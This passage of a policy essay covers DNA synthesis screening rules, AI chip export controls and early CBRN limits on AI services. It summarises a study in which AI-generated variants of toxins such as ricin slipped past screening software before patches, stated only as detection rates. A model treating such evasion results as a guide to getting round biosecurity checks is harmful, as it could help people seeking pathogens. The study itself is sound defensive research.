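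Companies began screening DNA orders on their own. In 2002 scientists announced that they had built poliovirus from its published sequence, and private groups developed screening software in the following years (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). Most suppliers now belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check both the sequence ordered and the customer. But membership is voluntary (Transformer, *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*), and Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20% of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened.

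Benchtop synthesisers complicate screening because they make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The manufacturer can check the customer once, at the sale, but sees later orders only if the machine sends them out for checking.

### From a funding condition to a verified one

The US government first made screening a formal condition of research funding in April 2024, with the *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Recipients of federal life sciences research funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The new framework takes full effect in October 2027.

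| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | The same |
| How a supplier qualifies | Mainly by attesting to its own compliance | By using screening that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, checking customers, and keeping records for at least eight years |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers report unresolved concerns, and verified screeners report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI |
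| Benchtop synthesisers | Covers their sale | Also requires the machine to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |

The new policy applies to orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA. NIST will write the standards and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. The health and agriculture departments will maintain a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years over a violation, which can also count against the whole university.

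Reactions were mostly favourable, with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder, although its key wording is vague and it binds only federally funded researchers. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, notes that laboratories can alter DNA without ordering any, and that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones. Manufacturers may offer to buy back old machines but are not required to.

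A private laboratory can therefore still buy from a supplier that does not screen orders. Closing that gap requires a law, and Congress has several drafts. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, from Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. NTI wants Congress to merge two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

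The campaign has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, along with Nobel laureates and leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Although this doesn't make the proposal wrong, a screening law would suit AI companies, since it puts a safeguard between their models and a finished pathogen and makes a different industry responsible for it.

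### Rules outside the United States

Other governments are at earlier stages. Britain issued voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with binding duties for suppliers. To become law, it needs the agreement of the European Parliament and member governments. New Zealand has also proposed measures, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, regulates biotechnology research according to risk but has no detailed procedure for screening DNA orders. Some Chinese suppliers belong to the industry consortium and say they screen, but by January 2026 only one had attested to meeting the American framework.

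In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) expects American rules to spread more through trade than through diplomacy, because foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to comply. This is plausible for companies with large American sales, but suppliers that sell only at home have no such incentive, and American officials know the least about their customers.

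### Testing the software against redesigned proteins

Screening software looks mainly for sequences that resemble known threats. AI design tools can now propose proteins that might do the same thing as a natural protein despite having a different sequence. A study led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, published in *Science* in October 2025, tested whether screening software would recognise such proteins.

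The researchers chose 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, and used openly available software to generate about 76,000 variants. They ran the corresponding DNA sequences through screening tools that suppliers use. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* explains that the work took place entirely on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would be toxic.

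The screening tools flagged nearly all of the natural proteins but missed many variants. *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (Ticong, 2025) reports that one tool caught only about 23% of the variants and that, in some tests, the software missed every ricin variant. The researchers told the software makers about the gaps, and most of the makers issued patches before publication. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues) reports that average detection then reached 72%, and 97% among the variants that computer measures rated more likely to work like the original protein.

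The 97% figure matters more for safety, because a variant that no longer works is harmless and flagging it is a false alarm. But the figure depends on computer predictions of which variants would work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) later tested four patched tools on shorter pieces of redesigned sequences. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. Screening had therefore kept up with this particular threat, though Horvitz still calls for new methods that rely less on resemblance. Today's software would have little to compare a protein to if it had no natural relative.

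The team did not publish its sensitive data and code. IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation that helped with the study, holds them in tiers according to how dangerous they could be. Researchers who request access must say who they are and what they plan to do, and IBBIS reviews each request. This lets other scientists check the results without making the variants available for anyone to download.

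Endy warned that attention to software flaws could distract from the larger danger of secret state weapons programmes. A government with its own synthesis equipment would not need to order DNA. Screening is better suited to stopping individuals and small groups, so it complements export controls and intelligence work.

### What screening costs

The most favourable estimate comes from a British cost-benefit study, which found that mandatory screening would yield about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Hovde and colleagues, who work for an advocacy group and a think tank and support a mandate, expect a similar result in the United States.

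The ratio depends heavily on guesses about very rare events. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule costs £1 million a year and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost £100 billion. If the rule cut the annual chance of disaster by 0.0035 percentage points, it would return £3.5 million a year. No one can measure a change that small, so the estimate mainly shows that a cheap precaution can be worthwhile even if it reduces the risk only slightly.

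Screening seems cheap. Several tools are free, and the main expense is paying skilled people to review flagged orders, nearly all of which are false alarms. James Diggans of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience says that "close to zero" people have tried to make malicious proteins.

A supplier's costs therefore depend on how sensitive its screening software is. If a company receives 10,000 orders a week, the software flags 1% of them, and each review costs $40, the company spends $4,000 a week, or 40 cents per order. If the company makes the software more sensitive so that it flags 5%, the cost rises to $2 per order, and 500 customers, almost all of them doing legitimate work, wait for an answer instead of 100.

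Those delays bother scientists more than the price. Nearly all the suppliers and customers Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest burden was not knowing what counted as adequate screening. Suppliers couldn't tell whether they were spending more than their rivals. Scientists couldn't predict which sequences a supplier would flag or what documents it would demand. A clear standard should reduce both problems. The report also proposes letting screeners see which institutions already have permission to handle dangerous pathogens, so that researchers there could skip repeated checks.

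A company that screens voluntarily may lose business to one that does not. According to NTI, the 2026 policy's preamble acknowledges this. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, which describes a free automated screening system, suggests that states have likewise hesitated to regulate for fear of putting their own companies at a disadvantage, and that free tools could remove this obstacle.

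The American policy partly avoids the problem because it binds the buyer. Satellite controls applied to American sellers, so a European manufacturer gained by avoiding them. Under the screening policy, a Chinese supplier that skips the checks loses its federally funded American customers. Hovde and colleagues see this as an advantage for American companies, which they say hold 55% of the world market. Laboratories that buy cheap bulk DNA from China may disagree, since they would pay more if those suppliers chose not to comply.

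The advantage may also disappear for exports. NTI wants Congress to make American suppliers screen foreign customers as well, and some of those customers could switch to a supplier abroad that does not screen orders. They would have less reason to switch than satellite buyers had, because legitimate customers usually get their DNA after a short check.

Hovde and colleagues doubt that established companies want screening rules to keep out newcomers, as some policymakers fear. Four companies control much of the bulk market, but they compete fiercely, and small companies mostly sell specialised DNA for which screening is a minor part of the cost. The argument is reasonable as long as free screening tools can pass NIST's tests. If only expensive commercial tools passed, start-ups would find the rules much harder to meet.

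### The bird flu papers and the Dutch export licence

Screening leaves scientists free to publish. Limits on research and publication can harm science more than screening does. The best-known attempt to impose such limits began in 2011, after Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had separately created versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. The two scientists wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic, but critics thought their papers would help someone cause one.

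In December 2011 an American advisory board, the NSABB, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. Officials hoped to share the full papers with scientists who had a legitimate need, but no system existed for deciding who qualified. Export law made sharing harder, because the withheld details would not have counted as published and sending them to a foreign flu laboratory could have required a licence. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions and recommended publishing them in full, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. Both appeared in full that spring and summer.

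The Dutch government had meanwhile told Fouchier to get an export licence before sending the final manuscript to *Science*, because H5N1 was on the EU's control list. He objected, but then applied and received the licence in April 2012. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, challenged the requirement in court. EU rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain, but in 2013 a Dutch court held that neither exemption applied. An appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether the government could require such a licence.

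The case left European scientists without a clear answer and showed a weakness in the exemption for published work. A published paper needs no licence, but its author may need one to send the manuscript to a journal. The licence also did not limit who could read the paper, because the government approved its export for worldwide publication.

The dispute slowed research. In January 2012 flu scientists agreed to pause this type of experiment, and the pause lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding some similar work on flu and two coronaviruses, a restriction it lifted in December 2017. Supporters wanted these delays. It is hard to know what researchers would have learned without them, because nobody knows which experiments would have succeeded.

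The United States tightened its rules again in July 2026. In an article quoted in Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health explained that the new policy treats some research as too risky to pursue, requires institutions to monitor risks, and holds researchers and funders accountable for reporting them. *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought officials could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". Gronvall, who considers DNA screening necessary, thought the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious diseases. A scientist can resolve a flagged DNA order by sending documents, but an unclear ban may stop the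 scientist from proposing the experiment.

### Limits on design tools and data

Some specialists want safeguards earlier, in the AI tools that design proteins. Like fermenters, these tools are difficult to control because they also have beneficial uses. They can help create treatments and detect pathogens, as *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* explains, and scientists have already used them to design proteins that bind to flu and COVID-19 viruses. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that the US government's AI testing centre evaluate the most advanced design tools for dangerous abilities, including those that universities give away. Officials would then at least know which tools deserve concern before they restrict any.

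Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio, a proof of concept described in NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, puts a hidden watermark in AI-generated proteins without impairing their function. The watermark could help a supplier recognise where a design came from, but only if the designer used a tool that adds it. A supplier can therefore infer little about an order's safety from a missing watermark.

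Developers can also withhold data from their models. The Arc Institute, a California research organisation, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, a genome model it released in 2025. This made the model worse at working with those viruses. But the institute published the model's weights, and the missing genomes are mostly public, so a capable team could try to train the model on them. Withholding data is more effective when the data are new and only a few laboratories have them.

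The United States has begun to restrict biological data for broader security reasons. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has limited transactions that would give China and five other countries access to genetic data on more than 100 Americans. In January 2025 BIS imposed export controls on some advanced laboratory instruments that analyse cells and proteins, partly because the instruments produce data suitable for training biological AI models.

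## AI chips: export controls on computing hardware

Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to enriched uranium, because training a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) takes thousands of them and a developer cannot copy them. By contrast, biological data and protein-design software spread as easily as any other file, and an AI developer can copy a rival's data and read about its algorithms.

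Very few companies can supply AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that AI developers use. TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, three firms make the high-speed memory that sits beside them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. In March 2022 Stewart noted that only TSMC and Samsung could make chips with features smaller than 10 nanometres on a commercial scale. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, has since done so with older ASML machines, though in smaller numbers and with more defects.

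American law covers most of this chain, even outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for a chip made in Taiwan if its maker used certain American software or equipment, as practically every advanced chip factory does.

The comparison with uranium is imperfect for two reasons. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched, as it was in the 1940s, but a chip is only powerful compared with others on the market, so officials have to keep revising the threshold for controls. Power reactors also run on uranium enriched far below weapons grade, whereas a drug company and a weapons laboratory would want the same chip.

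### How Nvidia designed around the threshold

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and had a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on.

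Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second, so it needed a licence. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, the same processor with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. The A800 also scored 4,992 but needed no licence. Nvidia later slowed the links on its faster H100 to make the H800.

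BIS had included link speed because thousands of chips have to share results constantly when they train a large model. Slower links made training harder but did not prevent it. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, the basis for its better-known R1, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers wrote software to compensate for the slower links.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, so a score of 4,800 was enough on its own to require a licence. It also added lower limits that took chip area into account, to stop companies from replacing one powerful chip with several small ones. One of these limits began at a score of 2,400, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368.

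| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Treatment for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until the October 2023 rule |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | About 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The H20 was slow at training models, but its memory was faster than the H100's, which made it good at running trained models. The score did not measure memory speed. Unlike CoCom's old measure of computer performance, the score was easy to calculate from a data sheet, both for exporters and for the engineers who designed the H20.

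### The AI Diffusion Framework

Under rules aimed at China, Chinese companies could still rent chips in foreign data centres or buy them through intermediaries. On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed the requirement for some countries.

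Eighteen close partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy AI chips almost freely. China, Russia and about 20 other countries faced refusal. Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, had a national quota of 790 million points on the processing score through 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the quota allowed roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders did not count towards the quota, and approved data-centre operators could exceed it if they met security conditions.

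The framework also created a licence category for model weights, because a country that could not buy the chips might otherwise import the finished model as a file. Steptoe, a law firm, calls these the first export controls on weights. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, the controls covered only certain advanced models, identified by the amount of computing used to train them, and exempted weights that developers had published.

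No company ever had to comply with the framework. On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS promised a replacement but did not say when it would issue one or what it would contain.

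The diplomatic complaint had some basis. The framework put Poland, a NATO ally, in the same group as countries with no American alliance, and the European Commission had objected when the rule came out because it split EU members into two tiers. The innovation complaint was a forecast, like ITIF's in 2019, because the rule was never in operation long enough to harm research. Companies had begun planning around it, but nobody measured what that cost them.

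On the same day, BIS issued guidance that drew less attention. It warned exporters that they might need a licence if they knew a customer would use chips to train an AI model for WMD or military-intelligence purposes on behalf of China or another embargoed country. The guidance applied the old catch-all control to AI training, and it remained in place after the framework ended.

### Selling the chips for a share of the revenue

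In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed an export licence after all. By August it had agreed to grant licences, and officials said they expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from the sales. The government had not issued a regulation codifying that arrangement when Nvidia reported its results that month, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call.

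In December 2025 President Trump approved sales of the H200 chip to selected Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The H200's performance score is more than six times the H20's and more than three times the limit that BIS set in 2023. The following month BIS began reviewing licences case by case for chips that scored below 21,000 and stayed within a separate limit on memory speed. It also capped each chip's shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The government collects its 25% through a tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way to China, presumably because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

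The new policy authorized large sales of AI chips to China. BIS licensed more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to House committee records described in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

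But the records list the chips as "Approved, not shipped". In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By then the Chinese government was rationing them too, by requiring import licences and considering each case separately (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. Each had American permission to buy up to about 100,000 chips, but most of these had to stay outside the mainland.

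Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026. It then stopped shipping them and left further sales out of its forecast, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). If the US government collected 25% of all $2.4 billion, it received $600 million.

### Smuggling, and Huang's testimony

Chips are small, valuable and easy to resell, and smugglers have moved them in large numbers. CNAS estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little is known about the scale of the smuggling.

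A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. According to the US Department of Justice, they and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors announced the pleas on 8 December 2025, the same day that Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China. CyberScoop pointed out that investigators had described the chips in affidavits as among the most sensitive technologies under American export law. Prosecuting smugglers while allowing licensed sales is legally consistent, because officials check the buyers in licensed sales, but the two decisions are harder to reconcile as a judgement about how dangerous the chip is.

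In a bigger case, prosecutors charged several people in March 2026 with diverting servers containing Nvidia chips to China. The allegations involved machines from the American manufacturer Super Micro. On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added a third defendant to two from the earlier case, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). The indictment alleges that some of the diversion was for Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia products, and for its customers. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

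Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged for the first time that smugglers were getting the company's chips into China when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed was diverting them. Senators also asked him about his affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang does not believe that the former executive is a Chinese asset, and China has denied the allegation. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported a Justice Department official's statement that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

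The testimony was most useful on the supply chain. Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies, which rent them out. Asked about companies that rent computing power to others, Huang said their customers were "not my customers", and called identifying end users a real problem. The pesticide company in the reaction-vessel example had to sign for its vessel and explain its purpose, but the end user of a chip may be three or four contracts away from the exporter and may never handle the hardware.

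Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help establish where its chips are, though Huang said that some customers and countries might not accept it. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a signal from a server and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A few trusted servers in different places could therefore show whether a chip was in Singapore or Beijing, but not who was using it.

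Congress was considering making such checks compulsory. A senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. It includes three measures on chips, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment. A former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) said the bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. A year earlier Nvidia, with White House support, had lobbied successfully to remove a similar measure from the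 previous defence bill. As of 9 December neither house had voted on the new text.

The tracking requirement may be weaker than it sounds. The version that a House committee passed in March would have given companies a year before they needed any security mechanism, and periodic inspections of the buyer's premises were among the options. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), by a blogger with no legal background, points out that a smuggler who knows when the inspectors are coming can move the evidence. Nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for that reason.

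### From denying weapons to keeping a lead

BIS justified the 2022 rules by saying that China could use advanced computing to develop weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its citizens. But the officials behind the rules had a wider aim. Three weeks before BIS issued them, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and must keep "as large of a lead as possible".

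Keeping a lead is a different goal from nonproliferation. Stewart explains that since the Cold War, multilateral export controls had been neutral between countries, and governments had used sanctions to single one out. Rivalry with China made export controls look more like sanctions. Stewart warned that China was so deeply involved in world trade that careless controls could hurt the countries imposing them.

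Other suppliers have less reason to help with chip controls than with nuclear ones. France and Japan are safer if Germany refuses to sell centrifuge parts to a country seeking its first bomb, but if ASML stops selling chipmaking machines to China, the Netherlands loses the revenue while the United States gains most of the lead over China. The Netherlands and Japan did restrict some chipmaking equipment in 2023 after months of American pressure, but they did so under their own national rules and without naming China. The MATCH Act exists because Washington wants them to go further.

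Allies will join controls aimed at one country when they see the danger themselves. More than 30 countries promised similar export restrictions on Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Stewart thought their joint response might lead to a new way of coordinating controls. It is harder for the United States to argue that Chinese AI presents the same kind of danger when it takes a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales to China while asking the Dutch government to give up ASML's sales there on security grounds.

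China has responded with export controls of its own. Its export control law allows countermeasures against states that abuse such controls, and in 2021 it sponsored a UN resolution on peaceful uses of technology, which many Western states opposed. It has since restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which chip or defence manufacturers need. In July 2026 Beijing called the three American chip bills a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Economic studies of the chip controls rarely count this retaliation.

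Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, attribute the change of aim to American officials' failure to define "weaponization". The officials justified their rules by the danger of AI-assisted weapons, but without a definition they regulated computing power, which they could measure. When the Trump administration reversed course, it therefore did not have to show that any danger had receded, and it argued about industry and diplomacy instead.

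They also think computing power is a poor guide to military danger. Ukraine's forces run small AI models on processors about 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese-made dataset called Zhousidun is for training software to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers, which doesn't require a frontier model. These examples show convincingly that chip limits do little to restrict AI in conventional weapons. They are less relevant to CBRN weapons, where the worry is that a general model could explain difficult biology or chemistry, because such models have so far needed a lot of computing power to train.

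Gupta and Reddie propose regulating AI by tested ability and intended use instead. Their definition of weaponization includes the ability "to create a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict". This definition would cover much ordinary military technology, and a government that wanted to stay ahead of China could use it to justify nearly all the existing chip controls.

### What the controls cost American companies

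Most of the sales figures come from the companies. After the United States began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supply commitments it could no longer use. It said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and would lose about $8 billion in sales the next. AMD recorded charges of about $800 million for its own chip for the Chinese market. These write-downs are among the most reliable figures in the debate, because auditors check them and the chips were designed for a market that closed.

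Nvidia's larger claims are less certain. In August 2025 it estimated the Chinese market for data-centre products at about $50 billion that year. That figure covers the whole market, which Nvidia could have won only if Washington had let it sell competitive chips and Beijing had let Chinese companies buy them.

Other companies' early forecasts were badly wrong. When the 2022 rules came out, Lam Research, an American maker of chipmaking equipment, expected to lose $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales in 2023. Chinese factories responded to the rules by stocking up on older machines that were still allowed, and China's share of Lam's revenue rose from 26% in the year to June 2023 to 42% in the following year.

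The best independent evidence comes from *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and their co-authors. It examined American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5% relative to those of other companies, an average loss of $857 million in market value each and $130 billion in total. Their revenue, profits, borrowing and employment also fell. The suppliers cut ties with the Chinese customers, as the government intended, but the study found no sign that they gained new customers in the United States or friendly countries to replace the ones they lost.

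The study is good evidence that controls hurt the companies directly affected, but it covers controls on named Chinese companies in general, not just the chip thresholds. The $130 billion reflects investors' expectations about future profits, not money the country has lost. As with satellites, the suppliers' losses also overstate the country's losses.

Forecasts of damage to research are more alarming. In *Decoupling Risks* (2025), ITIF, which receives money from technology companies, estimated that ending all American chip sales to China would cost the industry $77 billion in sales in the first year and reduce its research spending by about 24%. No government has imposed a complete ban, so the forecast is untested. But Nvidia, the company with the most at stake, increased its research spending from $7.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, a period that included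 both the October 2022 rules and the October 2023 revision. Smaller suppliers have no comparable boom to pay for their research, and the New York Fed study suggests that some were worse off.

### Did other buyers take the chips?

Nvidia grew because demand for AI chips outside China rose sharply. If a manufacturer can already sell everything it makes, a ban on sales to one customer costs it little because it can sell those chips to another. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips and buyers outside China want 120 at $30,000 each. A ban on sales to China costs Nvidia nothing unless Chinese buyers would have paid more. If demand outside China falls to 80 chips, the same ban leaves 20 unsold and costs Nvidia $600,000 in revenue.

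Nvidia's results look much more like the first case. In the quarter after the H20 restriction, its H20 revenue fell by $4 billion, but its data-centre revenue rose 5% from the previous quarter, to $41.1 billion, and was 56% higher than a year earlier, according to Fortune (2025). It also sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, according to AlphaStreet's record of the earnings call, so it found a buyer for some of the chips it had written off.

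By 2026 China accounted for little of Nvidia's revenue. In August the company forecast revenue of $108 billion for the next quarter, assuming it would sell no data-centre processors to China. In its results for that quarter, it reported $115.8 billion, including $2.4 billion from sales to China, which made up about 2% of its data-centre revenue. Without those sales, it would still have beaten the forecast by more than $5 billion. Nvidia also said in August, in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), that it expected revenue to grow by about 70% in its next financial year, and called this "a supply-constrained outlook".

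That phrase weakens Nvidia's argument that the controls have deprived America of a valuable market. If Nvidia could not make enough chips for its existing customers, it would have had to divert some from them to supply China. The shortage may not have affected every product equally, since customers want the newest chips most and Nvidia might have had spare H200s. Even so, these accounts offer little evidence of a large loss of current sales.

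Export controls could still reduce Nvidia's sales in the long term. Chinese developers who cannot rely on Nvidia's chips write their software for Huawei's, and may not switch back. That would matter most if the AI boom ended and Nvidia needed customers again. U.S. satellite makers faced a similar problem after 1999, when demand slumped just as foreign buyers were learning to do without American parts.

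### What China did without the chips

China had been trying to replace foreign technology for years before 2022, but the controls gave its chipmakers guaranteed customers. In mid-2026 domestic chips dominated the Chinese market, according to James, and Beijing's import licences helped to protect that position. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from 95% to nothing, a figure that supports his case for looser rules. Washington caused much of that fall, but since the H200 approvals Beijing has chosen to forgo some of the sales Nvidia is still losing.

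Chinese companies have more trouble making enough good AI chips than finding customers for them. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, less than a quarter of the number that BIS would license for China over six months. Huawei also relied partly on processors that TSMC had made for an intermediary, in breach of the rules. The equipment controls probably limit Chinese production more than the chip thresholds do, because Chinese factories cannot buy ASML's best machines.

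The shortage has slowed Chinese AI developers, but they are not far behind their American competitors. Stanford University's *AI Index Report* (2025) compared the best American and Chinese models on a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The American lead shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, compared models on a scale that combines many tests. It found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

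Both sides of the debate can cite these numbers. Critics of the controls point out that DeepSeek built R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had redesigned to be legal, and Gupta and Reddie cite this as proof that limiting hardware does not contain AI capability. Supporters answer that the H800 was a loophole, which BIS closed, and that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named the chip restrictions as the company's main problem, ahead of money. Chinese developers have also rented chips abroad, bought smuggled ones, and trained their models on American models' answers (distillation). No one has measured how large the gap would be without the controls, and comparing test scores cannot show this.

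Whether a seven-month delay justifies the controls depends on their purpose. It could be valuable to a government trying to stay ahead in a military competition, particularly if AI is improving quickly. For nonproliferation, the delay is short because several Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Once they do, anyone with suitable computers, including groups that never tried to buy a restricted chip, can use a capability that American controls kept from China for seven months.

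## Limits on what AI services will answer about weapons

Chip controls limit who can train a capable model. A developer that runs a finished model on its own servers can also decide, request by request, what the model will help customers do. The leading American developers now restrict help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons this way. Like the checks on the pesticide company that ordered a reaction vessel, these limits consider what the customer wants and sometimes who the customer is. How much good they do depends on "uplift", the specialists' term for how much AI adds to someone's ability to make such a weapon beyond what they could do with other tools.

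### What weapons specialists expected

In 2018, Bajema imagined Khan's network emailing centrifuge designs to workshops around the world. Bajema and Zarka (2025), in *Revolution or Evolution?*, took a calmer view of AI. Their year-long study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation looked five to ten years ahead and was funded by a Pentagon agency. They reviewed the literature, interviewed specialists, sent a survey of about 150 questions and held a scenario workshop. Respondents answered only on subjects they knew, so most core questions drew 20 to 42 answers about nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 about biological weapons and 17 to 34 about chemical weapons. Most respondents came from the United States and allied countries.

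The study follows a weapon through research, acquisition, production, weaponisation (turning the material into something usable) and delivery. A weapons programme has to complete every stage, so help with just one may make little difference.

| Weapon | Where the experts expected AI to help | What they expected to stay hard |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Simulation, component design, fine-tuning enrichment | Obtaining and processing uranium or plutonium |
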